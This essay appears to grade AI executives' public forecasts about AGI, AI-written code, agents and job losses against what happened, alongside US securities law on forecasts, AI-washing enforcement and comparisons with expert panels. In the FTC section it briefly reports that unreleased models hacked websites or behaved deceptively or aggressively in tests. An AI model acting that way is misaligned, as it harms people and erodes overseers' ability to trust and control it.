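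By 4 December the ordinary 10-year yield was 5.01% (Vizer, 2026, *10-Year Treasury Yield History*). Expected inflation accounted for 2.11 points, leaving a real yield of 2.90%. The ordinary yield had risen by 0.90 points in a year, all of it in the real yield. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, a real yield of 2.90% corresponds to growth of 1.9%, which is ordinary. If AGI were the only reason for the year's increase, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of vast wealth (or extinction) within ten years by roughly nine percentage points.

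Bond yields also rose for several other reasons. Robertson (2026) reports in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government was also set to borrow about $1.9 trillion in the year, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Heavy borrowing to build data centres shows that some companies expect a lot from AI, but it raises yields by increasing the demand for credit, whether or not the lenders believe in AGI.

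Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames high long-term bond yields on government deficits and thinks AI has little to do with them. When AI shares fell after the November midterm elections, the yield that investors expected on 10-year bonds ten years later did not fall. This test covers only one week, and unexpectedly strong job figures pushed yields up that week. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields fell sharply in October while AI shares were falling, because frightened investors bought bonds for safety. Neither episode isolates what investors think about AGI.

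### The safe harbour for forecasts

Investors can sue if they lose money after believing an executive's claim, but a claim is not fraudulent merely because it was wrong. American shareholders generally have to prove that the speaker misled them about something important, did so knowingly or recklessly, and caused their loss.

In 1995 Congress made it even harder to sue over forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as plans and predictions about a company's performance. It protects a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, shareholders lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. Several federal appeals courts treat these as separate defences, so meaningful warnings can protect an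 executive who did not believe his own forecast.

Congress wanted companies to share their expectations with investors, and worried that they would keep quiet if every missed target led to a lawsuit. That worry is reasonable, because an executive who honestly expects AGI in 2028 gives investors useful information by saying so, even if AGI arrives in 2035.

The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so it does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from suing. It covers only companies that already report to the SEC, which leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. It also excludes statements connected with an initial public offering, when buyers have the least experience of the company. Anthropic could not rely on it for forecasts in its November 2026 offering, but it can do so for forecasts it makes as a listed company.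 Investors who sue a company over a false statement in its offering documents also don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them.

Executives have other defences when the safe harbour does not apply. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. If a chief executive told investors he believed AGI would arrive by 2027, but did not mention that his own researchers had concluded it would take until 2040, the investors might have a case.

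Courts also dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", which is optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. This gives executives another reason to avoid specifics. "AGI will be the most important technology in history" is probably puffery. "We will have AGI by December 2027" is too specific for that defence, but it may qualify for the safe harbour as a forecast.

### Tesla's self-driving claims

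Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars closely parallel AGI forecasts, because he gave dates and missed them. In February 2023 shareholders sued Tesla and Musk in federal court in San Francisco. They alleged that the company had overstated how well and how safely its driver-assistance software worked and how soon its cars would drive themselves, and that its shares fell as the truth came out.

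Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the shareholders' complaint against Tesla in September 2024 but let them file a revised one. She treated some of the statements as protected forecasts. She found that the shareholders had not given enough detail to show that others were false when Tesla made them, or that the speakers knew they were false. Repeatedly missing deadlines suggests that an executive is bad at forecasting, but he may have sincerely believed each new date.

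Tesla's customers have got further by suing over a claim about the present. In 2016 the company announced that all the cars it was making had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In August 2025 another federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed groups of California drivers to sue together over that claim and others. She did not decide whether Tesla had misled them, but a court can examine what hardware was in a car in 2016. Musk had already said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computers in some older cars whose owners had paid for self-driving.

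### Lying about what AI already does

Regulators have also had more success with claims about existing products. "AI washing" is making false or misleading claims about a company's use of AI, usually to win investors or customers. The SEC announced its first AI-washing settlements in March 2024, with two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to choose investments, but had not built that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

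In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by saying that Nate's AI could complete purchases on almost any shopping website without human help. According to the prosecutors, Nate automated effectively none of these purchases, and workers in the Philippines completed them by hand. Investigators could check the claim against the company's own records without having to decide what counts as intelligence.

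Later cases have also concerned products that people were already using. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said testing had shown 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance. In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI, which marketed its software as a replacement for human sales staff, over its claims to small businesses about earnings and refunds. In October 2026 a group of state attorneys general sued a much larger company, OpenAI, for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

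### Why a false AGI date is so rarely punished

AGI forecasts are harder to challenge in court than Nate's claims. AGI has no agreed test, and executives often say only that it "could" arrive, so a company can usually dispute whether a forecast failed. Even if the forecast had a clear definition and a firm date, investors would usually have to show what the executive believed when making it, and executives rarely put in writing that they made up a date.

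Filing deadlines also limit lawsuits over long-range predictions. Shareholders must file most securities fraud suits within two years of discovering the facts and within five years of the false statement. If an executive promises AGI in ten years, the five-year limit will pass long before anyone can check whether the promise came true.

Investors who sue must also have lost money because of the claim. So far, many who believed AI executives have made large gains, and they are unlikely to sue because a system fell short of AGI. People who were not investors usually cannot sue under securities law, even if they suffered more. For example, a student who gave up on becoming a translator because an executive said AI would soon do all such work cannot sue for securities fraud.

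Some of this protection is justified. Public debate would suffer if people could be sued for honest mistakes about the future, and the US Constitution strongly protects speech such as an essay about where AI is going. But because of this protection, the lack of successful lawsuits over predicted AGI dates is very weak evidence that executives chose those dates carefully.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

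The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone lost money on shares, and it generally doesn't need to show that a company meant to deceive. Walker (2026) reported on 30 September 2026, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency had begun the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and a spokesperson later confirmed that it had sent both companies subpoenas.

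Most of what outsiders know about the FTC subpoenas comes from an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

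The FTC also asked for marketing materials, so it could compare what the companies told customers about safety with their own records. It planned to make senior executives testify about their products, and later in October Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported subjects of the inquiry do not include AGI forecasts.

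## Executives' dated forecasts and what happened

Courts and regulators have mostly not acted on AGI forecasts, but anyone can check a forecast after its deadline. Several well-known forecasts had deadlines between the middle of 2025 and December 2026. Executives tended to predict that AI would outperform people at everything sooner than it did. Their forecasts were more accurate on narrower questions, such as how much of their own companies' code AI would write, and AI advanced faster in mathematics than OpenAI had forecast.

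| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Half right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed, though probably by only a few months at Anthropic |
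| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Right at Anthropic, not shown elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models "may" reach the company's third danger level | End of 2025 | Right, on Anthropic's own cautious assessment |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI writing most of the code for Meta's AI research | October 2026 | Probably right |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Right, according to OpenAI |
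| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Right, and too cautious |

Three of these forecasts contain the word "may", so strictly speaking nothing could have proved them wrong. But anyone who gives Amodei credit for a "may" forecast that came true should be willing to count a failed one against Altman.

### Musk and "smarter than any one human"

Morris reported that Musk made his April 2024 forecast in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Marcus (2026) quotes the whole passage in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Musk reasoned that the amount of computer hardware devoted to AI was growing tenfold at least every nine months, and that software breakthroughs were adding to this. He also expected AI's total computing power to exceed that of all humans in about five years.

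Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, says the forecast for 2025 did not come true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, also marks it as missed. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts and results, calls it "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge. A defender of the forecast could point out that by the end of 2025 no human knew as much about as many subjects as the best models did.

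Musk himself doesn't seem to have believed that defence, because he made the prediction again a few weeks after his deadline. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of that year, and no later than 2027, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*.

He had also given another date in between. Taylor quotes him saying in 2025 that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would "for sure" arrive the next. The deadline for that forecast is the end of December 2026, and people are still better than AI at many things.

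On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus thinks Musk just pushed the old date back. That is mostly fair, since the deadline had moved by 24 months in almost 29. But the new claim leaves out physical work and otherwise sets a higher standard, because a system could be "smarter than any one human" overall and still be worse than a good accountant at accounting.

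Some of the coverage lowered that standard again. The Free Press Journal reported that AI would "match or exceed" people in "nearly every category" of digital work, and listed fields such as law, accounting and customer support, which it took from a summary circulating on X. Musk's own post, which says "anything", is the right text to check the forecast against in January 2028.

Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each of the two forecasts and got no answer. Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubts the forecasts, since a trillionaire has little reason to care about a million dollars.

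### Whose code did Amodei mean?

Amodei's forecast about code is the most disputed of these claims. He made it in March 2025 while answering a question about jobs, as transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was more cautious in saying that AI "may" write essentially all of it within twelve months.

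He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all code written worldwide, he was wrong, because AI was writing far less than 90% of it by September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed.

If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, he was closer. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff added to their shared projects. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's Claude Code coding tool, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Cherny had not edited a line of his own code by hand for more than two months. So AI probably passed 90% at Anthropic around the end of 2025, a few months after the deadline Amodei had sounded sure about, and reached "essentially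 all" before the March 2026 deadline, which he had hedged.

The wider reading is more natural, because Amodei was speaking to a foreign-policy audience about the future of employment and nobody had asked about Anthropic's engineers. He also went on to say that AI would eventually do everything humans can "in every industry". But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", so he may have been generalising from his own company, where people had the best tools and strong reasons to use them.

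Taylor calls the forecast "false in the relevant sense" because the number of lines AI writes is not what matters. Redwood Research makes a similar point, citing Anthropic employees' 2025 estimate that Claude was speeding them up by only 20–40%, even though it was writing much of their code. Both can be true. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that, the programmer saves 27% of the week and can get about 37% more done, or less if the AI's code needs a lot of checking.

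Amodei said much the same at the time. He told the audience that programmers would still have to decide what to build, how it should fit with other code and whether it was secure. He said AI would make them more productive until it learned to do those things too.

Zuckerberg worded his forecast better. Taylor quotes him guessing that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own coding and research efforts, and saying, "I don't mean autocomplete." He specified whose code he meant and excluded the easiest way to inflate the number. By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was probably right, though a figure from Meta would be better evidence.

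Amodei has since forecast something harder to achieve. At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering, Fortune reported. That range ends in January 2027. AI agents can now often finish a job that would take an engineer a day or more, but engineers also run projects that last for months. Whether AI will handle most of software engineering by then is debatable, and it looks very unlikely to handle all of it.

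### Agents, interns and discoveries

Altman's remark about agents comes from a January 2025 blog post. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* quotes the full sentence, which begins "We believe that, in 2025, we may see". AI Forecast Ledger lists it as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", omitting "may" and "first", and marks it as missed.

Altman's forecast that the first AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 arguably came true, since some companies did start giving coding agents real work that year. He also expected agents to "materially change the output of companies". A 20–40% speed-up at Anthropic would count as a material change if its employees judged it correctly, but an AI developer is not a typical company. When Altman published the post, Time described it as pointing to "more noticeable adoption" of AI at work, and that milder forecast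 did come true.

OpenAI has also set deadlines for itself. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* lists an AI research assistant about as capable as an intern, due by September 2026, and an AI researcher that works entirely by itself, due by March 2028. On 29 September 2026, Altman told OpenAI's developer conference that "we now have an AI research intern", according to Constantin's *We now have an AI research intern* (2026).

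He may well be right, given what OpenAI's models could do by then. But the claim is hard to check, because interns' work ranges from running experiments to tidying up references, and OpenAI was assessing its own work. The 2028 target will be easier to check, because a fully autonomous researcher shouldn't need supervision.

OpenAI's most interesting mistake was being too cautious. Taylor records that in 2025 the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In November 2026 mathematicians and AI together proved the Riemann hypothesis, a significant discovery that came more than a year before OpenAI expected one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did better when he said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. His forecast was either on time or a few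 months early, depending on how good a mathematician has to be to count as world-class.

Amodei got a less optimistic forecast right. At the March 2025 event he said that Anthropic's models were approaching AI Safety Level 3 and that "we may actually hit that this year". The company applies this label to models that could help an unskilled person do biological, chemical or radiological weapons work that would otherwise require something like a doctorate in virology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for that level, because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

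Most of these successful forecasts were about the speaker's own company. Amodei could see test results for models that the public had not heard of, and Altman could decide what counted as an intern. Executives therefore have an advantage in predicting their next product, but it may not help them much in predicting when AGI will arrive.

Executives also cite older forecasts that came true. In March 2025 Amodei said that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. They may have, but people are more likely to mention an old private forecast if it came true, so it deserves less weight than one they published beforehand.

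### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic seems to be the only AI company with an official forecast of this kind, according to Redwood Research.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Within five months, Anthropic had cited the essay in its submission as the source for its forecast, but wrote "expect" instead of "could". Jack Clark, one of the founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. By January 2026, Amodei gave powerful AI only a "decent chance" of arriving in one to two years.

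The submission listed four properties that powerful AI would have. By early December 2026, AI had some of them:

| Property | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering | No | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It has not shown the same ability across biology and engineering. |
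| Can navigate every interface available to a person doing digital work | Mostly | Agents can browse the web, write email and operate a mouse and keyboard, but not always reliably. |
| Can reason through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks | Partly | Agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jobs lasting weeks are more doubtful. |
| Can interface with the physical world | In a basic form | As early as 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had GPT-4 plan chemical reactions and run them on laboratory robots. |

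Anthropic could therefore say that AI has most of one property and some of two others. That would be misleading, because the Nobel Prize comparison makes the forecast remarkable, and a mediocre office assistant could have the other three properties.

Redwood Research proposed a stricter test based on what such a system should be able to do: carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do the same for most other research that people can do remotely, and automate the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong. That deadline is based on a generous reading of Anthropic's "early 2027". Staff at AI companies should find the AI research part fairly easy to judge, but outsiders may have to wait longer because companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

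Redwood Research also worked out what would have to happen along the way if progress was reasonably smooth. By March 2026, AI would succeed at most engineering tasks that take a day. By June it would succeed at most that take two weeks, and by September at most that take many months. By December it would do virtually all research engineering, much faster than people.

In December 2026, AI agents often finish jobs that take a day or somewhat longer, and AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research, but not nearly all of it. This is closer to where the schedule put AI in the spring, so progress seems to be at least six months behind schedule. The comparison is rough, because the schedule concerns work inside AI companies that outsiders rarely see. The forecast could still come true if there is a sudden breakthrough, but otherwise it will probably fail. Redwood Research had put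 its chance of success at about 6%.

Anthropic did not give a probability for its forecast, though governments had good reason to want one. "We expect" usually means more than 50%, but Redwood Research points out that other statements by Amodei and the company seem to suggest only a substantial chance. A miss would be weak evidence of overconfidence if Anthropic meant 50%, but would reflect quite badly on the company if it meant 90%.

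### Jobs and the pace of economic change

An AI system may be able to do a job years before any employer uses it to replace someone. The accuracy of job-loss forecasts therefore depends on what employers, customers and governments do as well as on the technology.

The best-known forecast is Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and that unemployment could rise to 10–20%. A podcast host asked him about it that July (The Singju Post, 2025). Nothing on that scale had happened by December 2026, but the forecast runs until mid-2030.

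Amodei has since made the timing less clear. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes him as saying in 2026 that powerful AI, able to do "most or all jobs", would probably arrive in "much less than 5 years", but he added that it might take another one to five years to spread into office work. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 and takes five years to spread, many of the job losses would come in 2033, well after the original deadline.

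At a bank's conference in Sydney in May 2026, Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026). He said OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology since launching ChatGPT but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Companies including HSBC and Amazon had, however, announced that AI was replacing some jobs.

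TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that in August he went further, telling the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". A recent survey had found that about 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. That growth is fast for most products, but about half of adults still did not use chatbots.

He gave a different explanation each time. In May he said people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer some of his messages, then gone back to answering some himself. In August he blamed inertia, saying people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. Many of the jobs may never disappear if the May explanation is right, but if inertia is the cause, the losses are only delayed and Amodei's warning could still come true some years after its deadline.

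Altman's admissions should count in his favour, since executives seldom volunteer that they were wrong. But they were also convenient, because in May OpenAI was reportedly preparing to file for a stock market listing, and public fear of job losses was bad for business. He contrasted himself with "some of the companies in our space" that talk about a jobs apocalypse, which most listeners would have taken to mean Anthropic. He also didn't say what numbers he had expected, so nobody can work out how wrong he was.

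He has not become more cautious about the technology itself. In July 2026, between the two admissions, he said on another podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans, according to Fortune (2026). The statements are compatible if AI can become extremely capable while most people's working lives stay much the same. But in that case, workers could learn very little from a correct AGI date about when to start worrying.

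### Forecasts that are still open

Many of the boldest dates have not come due. Taylor, Lockwood and AI Forecast Ledger between them record most of the following:

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, 2025 | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, "most likely" | End of 2027 |
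| Altman, 2025 | AGI, "probably" during President Trump's term | January 2029 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, with 70–80% confidence | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | AI that passes every human test | 2029 |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI | 2028 to 2030, or 2030 to 2035 |

Altman's forecast for 2026 could appear to come true just because OpenAI announces that it has. The company declared "the AGI era" in September, days after he made the forecast. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less definite when reporters asked whether GPT-6 Astra could be the start of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). His uncertainty gives outsiders reason not to treat the question as settled.

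Altman's memory of his earlier views is also unreliable. Marcus quotes him as saying, around the start of September 2026, that a year earlier he had not thought AI was on a short-term path to superintelligence. Marcus objects that in 2025 Altman had said GPT-5 could do anything a person with a doctorate could, but the two statements are compatible, since matching a doctorate holder falls well short of superintelligence. A better counterexample is the *Die Welt* interview, which Quiroz-Gutierrez first reported in September 2025. Altman said there that in "another couple of years" AI might make discoveries that would start to feel like superintelligence.

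Amodei's forecast of March 2025 is unusual because he stated his confidence in it as a number. At that level of confidence, a single miss would not show that he was badly calibrated. He also said that if progress stopped, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me". He gave a range of two to four years, so March 2029 is the fair date to judge him, though headline writers will probably use the earliest date.

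In the interview that Taylor quotes, Hassabis set a demanding standard for AGI. He said he would look for a system that could invent its own important scientific conjectures, such as "a new Riemann hypothesis", and thought this was probably three to five years away. Proving the existing Riemann hypothesis would not meet that standard, because Bernhard Riemann had already supplied the conjecture.

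AI Forecast Ledger records a different statement from Hassabis in the same year, that AGI was five to ten years away. If AGI arrives in 2032, his forecast will have been wrong by Taylor's entry but right by the Ledger's. A scorecard usually includes only one such quotation, but both can be accurate because people give slightly different answers in different interviews.

A scorecard's result also depends on which forecasts it includes. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve forecasts and found one correct, a success rate of 20%. The correct one was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not run an AI company, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of the four misses was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The other three were Musk's, Amodei's and Altman's, so the executives got none right and the 20% rate overstates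 their accuracy. The rate probably understates the accuracy of executives in general, because the Ledger deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions" and its settled forecasts leave out quieter ones such as Zuckerberg's guess about Meta's code.

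## How executives' forecasts compare with other people's

On AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard, executives got all three of their settled forecasts wrong. But AI is hard to predict, so that record is unusually bad only if the researchers, professional forecasters and critics who doubted the executives made more accurate predictions over the same period.

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception, and he thought they had been only a little too optimistic. Someone who read an executive's "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

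Much of his evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Every month, 339 experts answer the same questions as a group of superforecasters and a group of ordinary people (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include much-cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier developers. They give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasoning. The institute words each question before anyone knows the answer, which leaves much less room to argue later about what a forecaster meant. People still argue about what Amodei meant by "90 percent of the code".

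AI did better than the panel expected on these questions:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert); 50% by 2030 (median member of the public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
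| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. METR, a research organisation, tests how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

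The FrontierMath forecasts were the furthest off. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed that level in 2026. Todd's explanation for his own low forecasts probably applies to many other people's. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he was unsure whether that would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can get nearly full marks on a test that looked far too hard for it two years earlier.

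The work figures are less impressive than they look. Murphy and colleagues showed panelists a starting figure of 2% from an early version of an economics paper, but the later version implies about 4.1%, with a wide range. If Todd's numbers come from the same question, panelists expected the share to double, and it grew by about 40% from a higher starting point. Their forecasts may have been too low only because they started from the wrong number.

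Murphy and colleagues also asked experts how far AI would progress by 2030. The average expert gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, which was closest to what some company leaders were predicting, and a 28% chance to a "slow" one in which AI hardly improved on its 2025 abilities. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared the panel's results with claims by Amodei, Musk and Altman that gave specific dates. The experts' disagreement with the executives doesn't show who is right, but a year later the slow scenario looked much less likely than the rapid one.

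### Problems with the comparison

The executives did not answer LEAP's questions. Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's forecasts with company leaders' public statements, mostly about human-level or superhuman AI arriving between 2026 and 2029. So there is good evidence that the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress on several tests, but Todd's view that executives overestimated the pace only slightly depends on which of their statements one counts and how one interprets them.

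His rule for reading executives is also generous, because it gives a forecast up to three times as long to come true as the executive said. Amodei's forecast about code passes easily under this rule if he meant Anthropic's code. But a two-year forecast then means anywhere from two to six years, which is much less useful to someone choosing a career. Musk made his "smarter than any one human" forecast about 20 months before its deadline, so he would have until the middle of 2029.

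Checking forecasts before their deadlines also makes people seem to have underestimated AI progress. If someone predicts that AI will score 75% on a test by 2030, a higher score could show at any time that the forecast was too low, but no one can tell whether it was too high until 2030. A count of mistakes in such forecasts in October 2026 would therefore include those that were much too low and leave out those that will turn out too high. The FrontierMath forecasts were definitely too low, but the panel's record could look more balanced by 2030.

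The choice of subject matters even more, because optimists compare better with other forecasters on AI test scores than on job losses. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Executives did badly here, as Altman has admitted. An older analysis from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, found a similar split in a forecasting tournament on Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones.

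Todd has some stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for executives' hype. He looks better if almost everybody underestimated the pace of AI progress. But he also reports his own bad misses, and he did not write LEAP's questions.

### One year of forecasts

Forecasts for a single year avoid the problem of early checking, because all the deadlines pass together. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the answers from 421 people:

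| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
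| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

AI Digest recruited these people mainly through X and its newsletter, and they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

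The FrontierMath forecast owes much of its apparent accuracy to timing. While people were still answering the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, an earlier look at the survey, notes that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers. OpenAI's leaders presumably knew about o3's score before either group did, which gave them an advantage unrelated to good judgement.

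OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath and could see all but 50 of the problems and their solutions, so its scores might have exaggerated its models' ability. Later results on problems that no mathematician had solved make this less of a worry, since nobody could have given a model the answers.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People can therefore agree about next year's models while disagreeing by decades about AGI, so an executive who predicts the next model correctly has given rather little evidence that his AGI date is right.

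One of the survey's forecasts can be compared almost directly with an executive's. The median respondent saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that models could give much useful help to people without expertise. Amodei took that possibility more seriously, and his forecast about Anthropic's similar danger level was correct, but he made it a few months later and had seen his company's test results.

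### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast as bold as the executives', came from people who don't run an AI company. Published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, it is a detailed story in which AI takes over programming at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its numerical predictions make it unusually easy to check.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable parts of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. They revised this to about 75% in July. At that speed, something they had expected after 18 months would take 24.

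The accuracy of AI 2027's individual predictions varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated progress on that test. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

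The forecasters' scores also depend on choices that others might make differently. METR's time horizon grew almost exactly as fast as one central version of the forecasters' 2025 model implied, but only 66% as fast as their published graph showed. The two comparisons differ because the graph contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, while averaging over categories gave about 58–66%. The forecasters preferred the lower figures, which is to their credit, since they were scoring themselves.

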